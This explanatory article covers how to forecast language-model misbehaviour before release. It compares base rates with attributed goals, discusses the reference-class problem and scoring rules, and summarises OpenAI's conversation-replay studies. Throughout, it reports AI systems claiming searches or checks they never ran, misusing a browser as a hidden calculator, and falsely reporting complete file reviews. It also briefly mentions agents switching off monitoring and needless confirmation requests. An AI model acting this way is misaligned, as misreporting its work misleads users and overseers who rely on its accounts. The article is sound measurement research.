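# Forecasting what a language model will do: base rates compared with attributed goals and beliefs

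## Two ways to forecast a model's behaviour

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text a fragment at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and many can also search the web, run code and open files. Forecasting a model's behaviour means predicting what it will do, and how often, once people are using it. Developers and outside evaluators want these forecasts before a model's release.

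There are two broad ways to forecast what a model will do. A forecaster can count how often similar models behaved a certain way in similar situations, or work out what the model would do given what it seems to be aiming at and what it seems to take as true. The second way uses the everyday words "want" and "believe" to state hypotheses about behaviour. A forecaster can use these hypotheses without assuming that the model has a mind, and keeps them only if they predict well.

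### A check that never happened

Suppose an assistant sometimes tells users it has checked something when it hasn't. For example, a user asks whether a regulation is still in force, and the assistant replies that it searched and found nothing newer, but the log contains no search.

One way to forecast a model's behaviour is to count how often it occurs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a category of behaviour in ChatGPT traffic called "Lying About Tools", which covers misstated tool outputs and invented results. Despite its name, the category's description doesn't require a motive. With GPT-5.2, the rate was 65.0 per 100,000 replies. A forecaster who knew only that figure might have predicted the same rate for the next model in the study, GPT-5.4. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, instead took real conversations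 with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted again. This gave a forecast of 198.2 per 100,000, and the rate in real use was 206.8.

The other way is to suppose that the model wants its answer to look well supported. Claiming to have run a check takes less work than running it, and a user who cannot see the log cannot tell whether the check was run. False claims should therefore be more common where checks are long and tedious, and less common where the user can easily catch them. A forecaster can predict this without a count of false claims from the deployment in question.

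*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites Greenblatt's hypothesis that agents optimise for "apparent success". The study itself compares an agent's final report with the record of what it did, without measuring motive. In 1,140 runs of file-review tasks across twelve models, agents left at least one assigned file unopened 67.9% of the time. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files.

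But the same false claims could come from a false belief rather than a goal of looking thorough, and counting them cannot distinguish the two. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) found that agents overclaimed much less when a tool's response disclosed its limits, in all but one family of tasks. This suggests that the agents had misjudged what the tool had done, since a model that only wanted to look thorough could have ignored the disclosure. The distinction matters in practice because clearer tool messages would correct a mistaken belief but might do little to change the goal.

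### Four things a forecaster may be asked for

A forecaster can predict a rate across a deployment, such as 198.2 per 100,000, or whether the rate will rise or fall. The direction is easier to predict, since a forecast of 80 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 would have been badly wrong about the rate but right that it would rise.

A forecast for a single situation should be a probability, even when the forecaster has the exact prompt, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave models small tables with one missing entry, told them not to guess, and allowed them one tool call, which would have filled the gap. Qwen3-32B answered 256 such prompts twice each, and in 33 of the 512 answers it committed to a conclusion that its evidence did not support. These failures came from 31 prompts, 29 of which produced a failure on only one of the two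 attempts.

Last, a forecast may concern whether a behaviour will occur at all. In Bronder's parallel test, a version of Gemma 4 made the tool call all 512 times. That result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 0.58%, or 5,800 failures in a million similar tasks. The forecast therefore depends on how many chances the model will get, and also on whether anyone has thought of the behaviour. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and there was no earlier rate from which to forecast it.

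### Dennett's three stances

The standard description of the second way of forecasting comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagines playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its moves. One could take the physical stance and use the laws of nature to work out how the machine's physical state will change. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. One could instead take the design stance, ignoring the hardware and assuming that the machine will do what its program was designed to do, which works as long as nothing breaks.

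Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for either approach, even for their designers. An opponent can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine is rational, working out the best move given its goals and information, and predicting that move. The prediction fails when the program is badly designed and misses good moves.

All three stances apply to the assistant. Taking the physical stance would mean following the arithmetic through billions of numbers. From the design stance, a forecaster reasons that the developer trained the model to search whenever a fact is missing, so it will search. From the intentional stance, the forecaster predicts what the model will do from the goals and beliefs they attribute to it, including beliefs about what the user can see.

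In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets out the last method as a procedure. The forecaster treats the system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its position and purpose, and then which desires. The forecaster then predicts that the system will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The method is appealing because it can work in a situation nobody has tried before. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and anyone can predict which way it will go without having read any maze experiments.

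The method's flexibility is a weakness. When a prediction fails, people first adjust the information or goals they attributed to the system, and only later doubt that it is rational. If the assistant claims to have run a search that it didn't run, even though the user can check the log, a forecaster can always add that the assistant didn't know the log was visible. One such adjustment may be correct, but a forecaster who makes one after every failure is no longer predicting anything.

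Dennett uses a lectern to show that attributing goals and beliefs to something may not help predict it. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but everyone already knew that it would stay put, so the attribution adds no predictive power. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) treats this problem mathematically. It counts an attribution as permissible if the system's behaviour is the best possible way of reaching the attributed goal in the environment the system supposedly believes it is in. The paper proves that every system has at least one such attribution, possibly a trivial one, and that in general there are many. It is therefore easy to find a goal that fits past behaviour, and an attributed goal is useful for forecasting only if it predicts something the forecaster did not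 already know.

Even a good attribution tends to give coarse forecasts. Dennett concedes that nobody can use one to predict a stock trader's exact orders, though we may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. Similarly, saying that the assistant "wants to look well supported" may help a forecaster predict where false claims will be common, but not the specific figure 206.8.

Dennett also holds that a system really does have beliefs if its behaviour can be predicted in this way reliably and across many situations. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) draws on that view to argue that some model behaviour is evidence of beliefs and desires. A forecaster can attribute beliefs and desires to a model to predict its behaviour without deciding whether it really has them.

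### The inside view and the outside view

In psychology, Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) drew a different distinction, between what a forecaster knows about the case at hand and about how similar cases turned out. For the sales of a new novel, the first kind of information includes the author, style and plot, and the second is the sales of novels in general. Kahneman and Tversky called the two ways of reasoning the internal and external approaches, which are now usually called the inside view and the outside view.

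Kahneman and Tversky complained that people neglect the outside view even when the figures are available. Writers and scientists underestimate how long a project will take despite often having missed deadlines before, an error they call the planning fallacy. A building, for example, opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent risks of 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

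A description of the task can also mislead someone forecasting what agents will do. Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts and tasks whose files fitted within the amount of text each model can take in at once, and nothing was broken. From that description alone, one would expect the agents to open every file, but they did so in only 32.1% of runs. With the outside view, it is hard to choose the reference class (the set of past cases whose frequencies one applies). In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), agents working at a command line tried to verify a finished solution 99.5% of the time on average, so a forecast based on those cases could be the opposite of one based on the file-opening runs.

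Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to start from the class average and move towards one's impression of the case only as far as such impressions have proved predictive. An editor who expects a manuscript to sell in the top 5% should forecast sales somewhat below that. If the editor's past impressions had no predictive value, the forecast should be the average. They offered this method as a suggestion that nobody had yet evaluated systematically.

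Kahneman and Tversky's distinction between the outside and inside views concerns where the evidence comes from, while Dennett's concerns what the forecaster assumes about the system. Choosing between the outside and inside views is therefore different from choosing between counting and attributing goals. For example, a forecaster takes the inside view without mentioning a goal when they read the settings of one deployment, see that the search tool is switched off, and predict that no searches will happen.

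Forecasters can also infer a goal from a table of frequencies. Smyth and colleagues ran most models 100 times each. Claude Opus 5 left files unopened in 61 runs, admitted this in 25 of them and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 36. Grok-4.6 left files unopened in 82 runs, admitted this in 20, kept quiet in 54 and falsely claimed a complete review in only 8. A goal of looking thorough fits both models, but the counts suggest a more specific one for Grok-4.6, perhaps looking thorough without stating a falsehood. That guess rests entirely on frequencies, but it implies that Grok-4.6 would admit to unopened files more often if asked a blunt yes-or-no question about whether it opened every file, which the table doesn't cover.

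### When past cases can stand in for future ones

Counting rests on an assumption called exchangeability: the order of the cases carries no information. Write 1 for a reply with a false claim and 0 for a reply without one. The replies are exchangeable if every reordering of the same sequence is equally probable,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n)) for every reordering π.

Suppose two of a model's ten replies contain a false claim. If the ten are exchangeable, so that their order doesn't matter, the count is all the useful information in the record. If the eleventh reply belongs to the same sequence, the forecaster can use the count to predict it. One common estimate adds half a case to each outcome, giving (2 + ½)/(10 + 1), or about 23%. But if the two false claims were in the ninth and tenth replies, and the developer changed the model's instructions after the eighth, the count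 leaves out the most important information in the record, which is the order of the replies.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent, so counting the early tosses helps you predict the later ones.

With language models, the assumption fails in at least two ways. A new model can have very different rates, as the jump from 65.0 to 206.8 shows, and a single model's rates also drift. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that, for the median category, the variation within one model's deployment exceeded the change from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions confound that comparison, but a forecaster has to account for those updates too. Having the new model answer old conversations accounts for the change of model, but not for users who arrive next month with different requests.

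Forecasting from attributed goals also assumes that something stays constant. The mouse prediction works without observations of earlier mice in the same room, provided this mouse still prefers cheese to cats. Similarly, a forecaster who extends "wants to look well supported" to a new setting assumes that the same goal will drive the model's behaviour there.

### Scoring a forecast

Four measures recur in work on these forecasts. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

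| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over cases; lower is better | Forecast 0.8: the score is 0.04 if the false claim appears, 0.64 if it doesn't |
| Log score | Minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened; lower is better | The false claim appears: a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22, a forecast of 0.01 scores 4.61 |
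| AUROC | Chance that a random case with the behaviour got a higher forecast than a random case without it; 0.5 is guesswork | With: 0.9 and 0.4. Without: 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities or rates and what then happens | Of 100 replies with a forecast of 20%, about 20 contain a false claim |

AUROC measures only ranking. Halving every forecast in the table's example leaves it at 0.75, though the probabilities are quite different. A forecaster who gives every reply the correct overall rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which replies will go wrong. The log score heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that then happens. If the forecast was zero, the penalty is infinite, which is one reason for adding the half case to each side of a count.

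None of these numbers means much alone. If false claims turn up in 206.8 replies per 100,000, a forecaster who says "never" every time gets a nearly perfect Brier score of about 0.002 without having learned anything about the model. A forecaster's score should therefore be compared with the score of a simple baseline on the same cases. For a new model, the natural choice is the previous-rate baseline, which predicts that the new model will misbehave as often as the one it replaces.

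On "Lying About Tools", the baseline was off by a factor of 3.2, compared with 1.04 for the forecast from replayed conversations. Over 100,000 replies, the replay forecast's log score was better by about 97 points. On "Fabricated Facts", where a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, the old rate was 267.7 per 100,000, the replay forecast was 127.2 and the eventual rate was 322.3, so copying the old rate would have been the better forecast. Across all 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4, replay beat the baseline in 11, but its average log score was slightly worse, by a margin well within chance.

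## Choosing the reference class

The previous-rate baseline depends on a choice of reference class, since it treats the old model's replies as the best guide to the new model's. A forecaster could instead use only last month's replies, only replies to legal questions, or replies from several developers' assistants. Each choice would give a different forecast.

### Venn's problem and Reichenbach's rule

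The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty survive another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups, and nothing about him determines which figure to use.

When one group lies inside another, Venn advised using the narrower one, as long as it has enough members. Overlapping groups are harder. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor can't use these figures to predict how an English patient with tuberculosis would fare there, because both could be correct whether nearly all such patients died in Madeira or nearly all recovered. Venn concluded that frequencies describe groups and not individuals, and that the doctor needs figures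 for English patients with tuberculosis.

The same difficulty arises with an assistant that makes false claims about its searches. Suppose it does so in 3% of replies to legal questions and in 0.1% of replies where its search tool is working. If the next user asks a legal question while the tool is working, the two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of thirty.

In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. He argued that narrower classes lead to more correct predictions in the long run. Suppose half of an agent's reports contain a false claim. Someone who predicts a false claim every time will be right 50% of the time. If the rate is a quarter on short tasks and three quarters on long ones, someone who predicts false claims only on long tasks will be right 75% of the time. Reichenbach would ignore any distinction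 that leaves the frequency unchanged, such as the first letter of a patient's name in a medical prediction.

The rule doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable, or what to infer when two classes overlap and nobody has figures for the overlap. Many philosophers agree with Reichenbach that no inference is possible in that situation, but Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that one can often still reach an informative conclusion. Someone forecasting a language model can also create the missing cases, which Venn's doctor couldn't do, by giving the model a few thousand legal questions with the search tool switched on.

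Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the definition of probability as frequency and also versions of the other main interpretations, including those that treat a probability as a physical tendency or as a person's degree of confidence. Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional. The chance of a false claim given a legal question and the chance given a working tool are then different quantities. Both can be right, but the forecaster still has to decide which one to act on.

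Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat probabilities about a patient as degrees of confidence. Devanesan replies that doctors would still have to decide which facts about the patient should determine their confidence. Forecasters who attribute goals to a model have the same problem. If they say there is a 70% chance that the model will act on its wish to look thorough, they need some set of similar situations to justify the 70%.

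### Making many forecasts at once

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) accept that the problem has no statistical solution for a single case, but argue that it becomes less serious when people make many forecasts. Suppose two forecasters estimate how likely each reply in a large collection is to contain a false claim. One groups the replies by topic and the other by tool. Both are right on average in every class they have checked, yet they often disagree about particular replies.

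Roth and Tolbert use the disagreement to find out which forecaster is wrong. They put replies into one group if the topic forecaster's probability is higher by more than some margin ε, and into another if the tool forecaster's is higher by more than ε. In each group, the two average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one is more than ε/2 from the true frequency. If the topic forecaster's average in a group is 10%, the tool forecaster's is 2% and the counted frequency is 9%, then the tool forecaster should raise its forecasts in that group by seven percentage points.

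The group is now a reference class that both forecasters must get right. Each correction lowers a forecaster's Brier score, which cannot fall below zero, so the corrections eventually stop. By then, the two forecasts differ by more than ε in at most a fraction ε of cases.

This requires many cases with known outcomes. For a margin of five percentage points, 95% confidence and initial Brier scores of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert's formula gives about 34,000 cases, which a popular assistant produces easily. But a five-point margin is far too coarse for a behaviour that occurs in 0.2% of replies, because forecasts of 0% and 2% would count as agreeing. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points and initial scores of 0.002, the formula gives about four billion cases. The formula is a worst-case bound, so fewer might be enough.

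The cases must also come from the same mix as those being forecast. Before release, a new model has no outcomes from real use. Two forecasters using this method could therefore agree about the old model and both be wrong about the new one.

### What defines a class for a language model

A forecaster defines the reference class by choosing the unit to count, the prompts, the model, its affordances (what it can do in its setting), the time window and the grader that determines what counts as the behaviour.

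Williams and colleagues report a rate of 206.8 per 100,000 replies for "Lying About Tools". If every conversation had ten replies and false claims occurred independently, about 2,050 in 100,000 conversations would contain at least one. If the false claims came in clusters of five in the same conversation, only about 410 would. The choice of unit matters even more for agents, since one run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Smyth and colleagues' rates per run are therefore not comparable with a rate per reply.

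The source of the prompts can change a rate by a factor of about a thousand. OpenAI tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of those concerning hate, whereas in ordinary use Williams and colleagues found hateful content in 11.4 replies per 100,000. The two kinds of rate can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

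Ordinary conversations can also be the wrong reference class. The ChatGPT figures exclude business customers on the Enterprise plan and conversations with attached files, so they may not apply to a law firm that uploads contracts. Forecasts based on recent conversations were better than those based on an older public collection.

For some behaviours, the model's predecessor is a good source of cases. GPT-5 produced disallowed self-harm content in 5.6 of every 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.1 did so in 5.5. But extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between the same two models. Williams and colleagues counted only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 models, so their rates may not hold for sibling models, such as faster versions released alongside them.

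One developer's model can be a poor basis for forecasting another's. In runs with unopened files, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review 59% of the time and Grok-4.6 did so 10% of the time. Pooling those runs gives a rate of 31%, which is a poor forecast for either model.

Affordances matter because some behaviours are impossible without them. ChatGPT's calculator hacking, for example, needs a browser tool. If half the conversations in a class have no browser, the rate for the whole class will be half the rate among conversations that have one. A forecaster who applies the class's rate to a deployment where every conversation has a browser will underestimate the behaviour's rate by a factor of two. When a model gains a new affordance, no earlier case includes it, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after such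 a change.

A long time window gives more cases and evens out seasonal changes, while a short, recent one is more likely to resemble the weeks ahead. Williams and colleagues used a long window and later suspected that a short one would have been better, because rates drifted during each deployment. But in the categories where rates changed most, they changed more between models than within one deployment.

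The grader is usually another language model, and different graders can produce very different rates for the same text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained language models on Polish writing from before 1918, had five other models grade the same 301 passages for prejudice. The highest rate was 6.3 times the lowest. A small change to the written criterion changed each grader's rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the choice of grader mattered much more.

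The choice of grader may affect comparisons less than it affects rates. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users when they shouldn't, compared the replies people preferred with those they rejected. Its three graders flagged inappropriate agreement at different rates, but all three found more of it in the same group. A forecaster who doubts the grader should therefore be more confident about whether a behaviour will become more common than about its exact rate.

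A grader may also favour its own writing. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, Cohere's Command-A model rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than two other judges rated the same answers. This is a reason for some caution about the ChatGPT figures, because the grader, GPT-5 Thinking, came from the same family as the models it graded.

High agreement between graders can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. If two graders each flag 100 of 10,000 replies, with no overlap, they still agree on 98% of the replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges appeared more consistent than they were because they gave most answers the same label, such as "safe".

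A forecast therefore predicts a particular grader's results. Williams and colleagues fixed their grading instructions in advance and used the same ones after release. Where OpenAI had changed its graders for the challenging prompts, they recalculated GPT-5's old figures so that a change of grader wouldn't look like a change in behaviour.

### Few close cases or many distant ones

Each of these choices can make a class narrower, which leaves fewer cases. Venn advised broadening the class until the added cases no longer made up for the loss in similarity. A forecaster can also use partial pooling to combine a narrow class with a broad one instead of choosing between them.

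Suppose a developer is about to offer its assistant to law firms. In a trial of 1,000 replies, 2 contained a false claim about a search, or 200 per 100,000. Across all customers, the rate is 30 per 100,000. The trial is the closer match, but two events are very little evidence, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 720 per 100,000. They are still some evidence that the rate is higher for law firms, because at a true rate of 30 per 100,000, a trial of this size would produce two or more false claims only about 4% of the time.

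To pool the two classes, the forecaster treats the broad rate as if it came from a chosen number of extra cases. If the narrow class has k events in n cases, the broad rate is r and the broad class gets the weight of m cases, then

estimate = (k + m × r) / (n + m).

With a weight of 10,000 cases, the broad class's rate of 30 per 100,000 contributes 3 events. The estimate is (2 + 3)/(1,000 + 10,000), or 5/11,000, which is about 45 per 100,000. This is a weighted average of the two rates, with one eleventh of the weight on the trial and ten elevenths on the broad class. Adding half a case to each outcome, as in the previous section, is also partial pooling, with a weight of one case and a broad rate of 50%.

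The answer depends heavily on the weight.

| Weight of the broad class, in cases | Estimate per 100,000 | Typical gap between narrow and broad rates that the weight assumes, per 100,000 | Total log score if 12 of the next 10,000 replies contain a false claim (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | no assumption | 94.6 |
| 100 | 185 | 172 | 94.0 |
| 1,000 | 115 | 55 | 92.7 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 17 | 96.9 |
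| 100,000 | 32 | 5 | 99.9 |

The weight represents how closely rates for particular groups of customers tend to follow the overall rate, not the number of cases in the broad class, which might be in the millions. In the usual statistical model for this calculation, a weight of 10,000 is appropriate if those groups typically differ from the overall rate by about 17 per 100,000. If hospitals, schools and banks have all differed from it by 50 per 100,000 or more, the weight should be nearer 1,000.

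Past forecasts can help set the weight. For each earlier launch to a new group of customers, the developer takes the trial count and overall rate known at the time, calculates the estimate under several weights, and scores each estimate against what happened. The table's last column does this for a case in which the law firms' eventual rate is 120 per 100,000. A weight of 1,000 does best, but only slightly better than 100. With one launch that could easily be luck, so the developer should choose the weight with the best average score over many launches or behaviours. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for 60 combinations of behaviour and release, and a record of that size could support at least a rough choice.

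Pooling helps only if the broad class is relevant. If the law firms' assistant can search case law and the ordinary assistant can't, the ordinary assistant's rate of false claims about case-law searches is a poor guide to the law firms' assistant's rate, however many replies it comes from. A developer could still use past launches of other new tools as the broad class.

### Outcomes with no usable reference class

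For some outcomes it is hard to find any relevant reference class, broad or narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this about human extinction caused by AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say no reference class is ever clearly correct, and that the difference between extinction and other events is "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. An insurer's estimate for car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to forecast, and extinction from AI is harder still.

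People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Without a suitable reference class or a well-tested theory, they argue, a probability is just a guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while specialist forecasters gave 0.38%.

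A good track record also can't show whose guess to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Even with the log score, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is more optimistic about forecasting unusual events. When a Greek exit from the euro seemed possible in 2015, no country had left the currency before, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still compare an exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction from AI is much less like anything in the past than a Greek exit was.

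Tetlock's example also illustrates the common complaint that people call any comparison that suits them "the outside view". Someone who wants a high probability for a Greek exit can pick failed negotiations as the reference class, and someone who wants a low one can look for a class in which exits are rare. The complaint is fair when the forecaster picks the class after seeing what probability it gives.

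Forecasters can guard against this by fixing the class and the scoring rule before they know the outcome, as Williams and colleagues did, or by reporting the forecasts from several plausible classes. The choice of class hardly matters if five classes give rates between 20 and 40 per 100,000, but if the rates run from 2 to 2,000, the forecaster should report that range instead of a single figure. Knowing what causes the behaviour also helps in choosing a class. If agents make false claims mainly because tool messages omit the tools' limits, those messages are a better basis for a class than the topic of the conversation.

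Narayanan and Kapoor accept an exception to the argument about extinction. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, they note, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the size rises. Researchers could similarly try to count smaller AI failures that might lead to a disaster, such as agents switching off their monitoring. Those counts would be useful forecasts in themselves, but nobody has a reliable model for estimating the probability of extinction from them.

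Before release, developers mostly want to forecast far more ordinary behaviour, such as false claims about tools or about files the model never opened. These claims are common enough to count, a grader can recognise them, and the next deployment will often resemble the last one. Most importantly, the forecaster can check within weeks whether the chosen class gave the right rate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weak for these forecasts. It is stronger when a model gains a new affordance or when nobody has yet thought of the behaviour. It is strongest for events that can happen only once and that depend on the actions of governments, companies and many AI systems.

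## Estimating rates by replaying real conversations

A new model has no track record before release, but its developer has many conversations with the old model. Deployment simulation, the method behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts already mentioned, replays those conversations to create a record for the new model. Williams and colleagues published their full study of the method in June 2026. Three of them had described an early version in December 2025.

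### How a replay works

The developer first picks user messages at random from recent traffic with the old model and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, leaving a conversation prefix. Suppose a user asked for a summary of a law, then asked whether it was still in force, then complained about the answer. If the second message were chosen, the prefix would end there and include the old model's summary, so the new model would have to continue from an answer it didn't write.

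The new model then writes one reply to each prefix, with tools and instructions as close as possible to those of the real product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet. The developer adds any new kinds to the list of known ones, writes grading instructions for each, and freezes the instructions. The forecast is the rate at which the grader flags these replies.

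After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model. It can then see whether the audit missed a kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and how close each forecast was. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing the forecasts and the later checks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

### The test on GPT-5.4

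The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment. Of the 20 categories, 11 were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty or evasion, such as claiming to be working in the background.

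For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They therefore couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but these forecasts came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

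### Forecasting the direction of change

Replay did well at forecasting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine kinds of harmful content, which gives 27 forecasts over three launches. In 13 of the 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

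Challenging Prompts was a weak baseline. It was right on 7 of the 13 large changes, while always predicting "up" would have been right on 8. Three of its six misses were on extremist content, where no model failed any of the test prompts, so the comparison gave no direction. On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, neither much better than chance. Replay's 12 out of 13 on large changes is still a good result, and it was right on 84% of them when the researchers included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover.

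The direction forecasts compare two replays, one with each model. If replaying makes harassment look rarer than it is for both models, the error largely cancels out in that comparison, but it remains when a forecaster uses the replay to predict a rate.

### Forecasting rates

Across 60 combinations of category and launch, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always much more common than others, so a forecaster who knows only that concealed uncertainty is common and extremist content is rare will already get a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

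Typical errors were also similar in size. Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller, so if the real rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by 1.5 times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times over all launches. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median was about 1.5 times for both replay and the previous-rate baseline. Replay's worst error was 21 times, compared with about 5 for the baseline.

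| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate per 100,000 | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Replay |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Replay |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Replay |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Old rate |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Old rate |
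| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

The researchers predicted that replay would have a better average log score than the baseline, but its score was slightly worse. To test the prediction, they reversed the signs of the 20 score differences between the two methods in every possible combination and counted how often the result favoured replay at least as much as the real one did. This happened in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the data don't support the prediction. The forecasts registered before release did no better (p = 0.64).

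This test depends heavily on a few common behaviours. In the April registration, the team entered GPT-5.2's rate for "Fabricated Facts" as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this raised p from 0.20 to 0.66. Replay's large gain on "Lying About Tools" roughly cancels its loss on "Fabricated Facts", and most of the remaining difference comes from calculator hacking. Twenty categories from one launch are too few to show which method is better in general.

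Replay was closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues argue that the large changes matter most, which is reasonable because a developer most needs a warning when something is about to get much worse. But this grouping puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because the baseline always forecasts no change and so is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in the first group.

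Before release, a forecaster also has only replay's predictions of which rates will change a lot. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted that the rates of eight categories would rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5. It was more accurate than the baseline in four of them, including "Lying About Tools", and less accurate in the other four, including calculator hacking. A large predicted change was therefore worth investigating, but it was a poor reason to discard the old rate.

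One way to correct a replay forecast is to replay both the old and new models, then multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new replay rate to the old one. In replay, GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000 and GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, which is almost no change. Comparing 36.5 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would make it look like a large fall. Multiplying 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than 36.5 is. The correction can also make a good forecast worse, as it would have for non-violent wrongdoing, where it would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to about 8 when the real rate was 11.4.

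### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start asking for different things, or because the replay doesn't behave like the real product. After release, the developer can separate these by replaying the new model on its own conversations. Write r(A→B) for the rate when model A answers prefixes from model B's traffic, and r(A) for A's real rate. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

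The left side is the total error. The first bracket measures the effect of changed conversations, because the model and the replay environment are the same and only the prefixes differ. The second bracket measures how faithful the replay is, because it compares how GPT-5.4 answers its own users' messages in replay and in reality. The two errors can cancel. If changed prefixes double the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will match the real rate.

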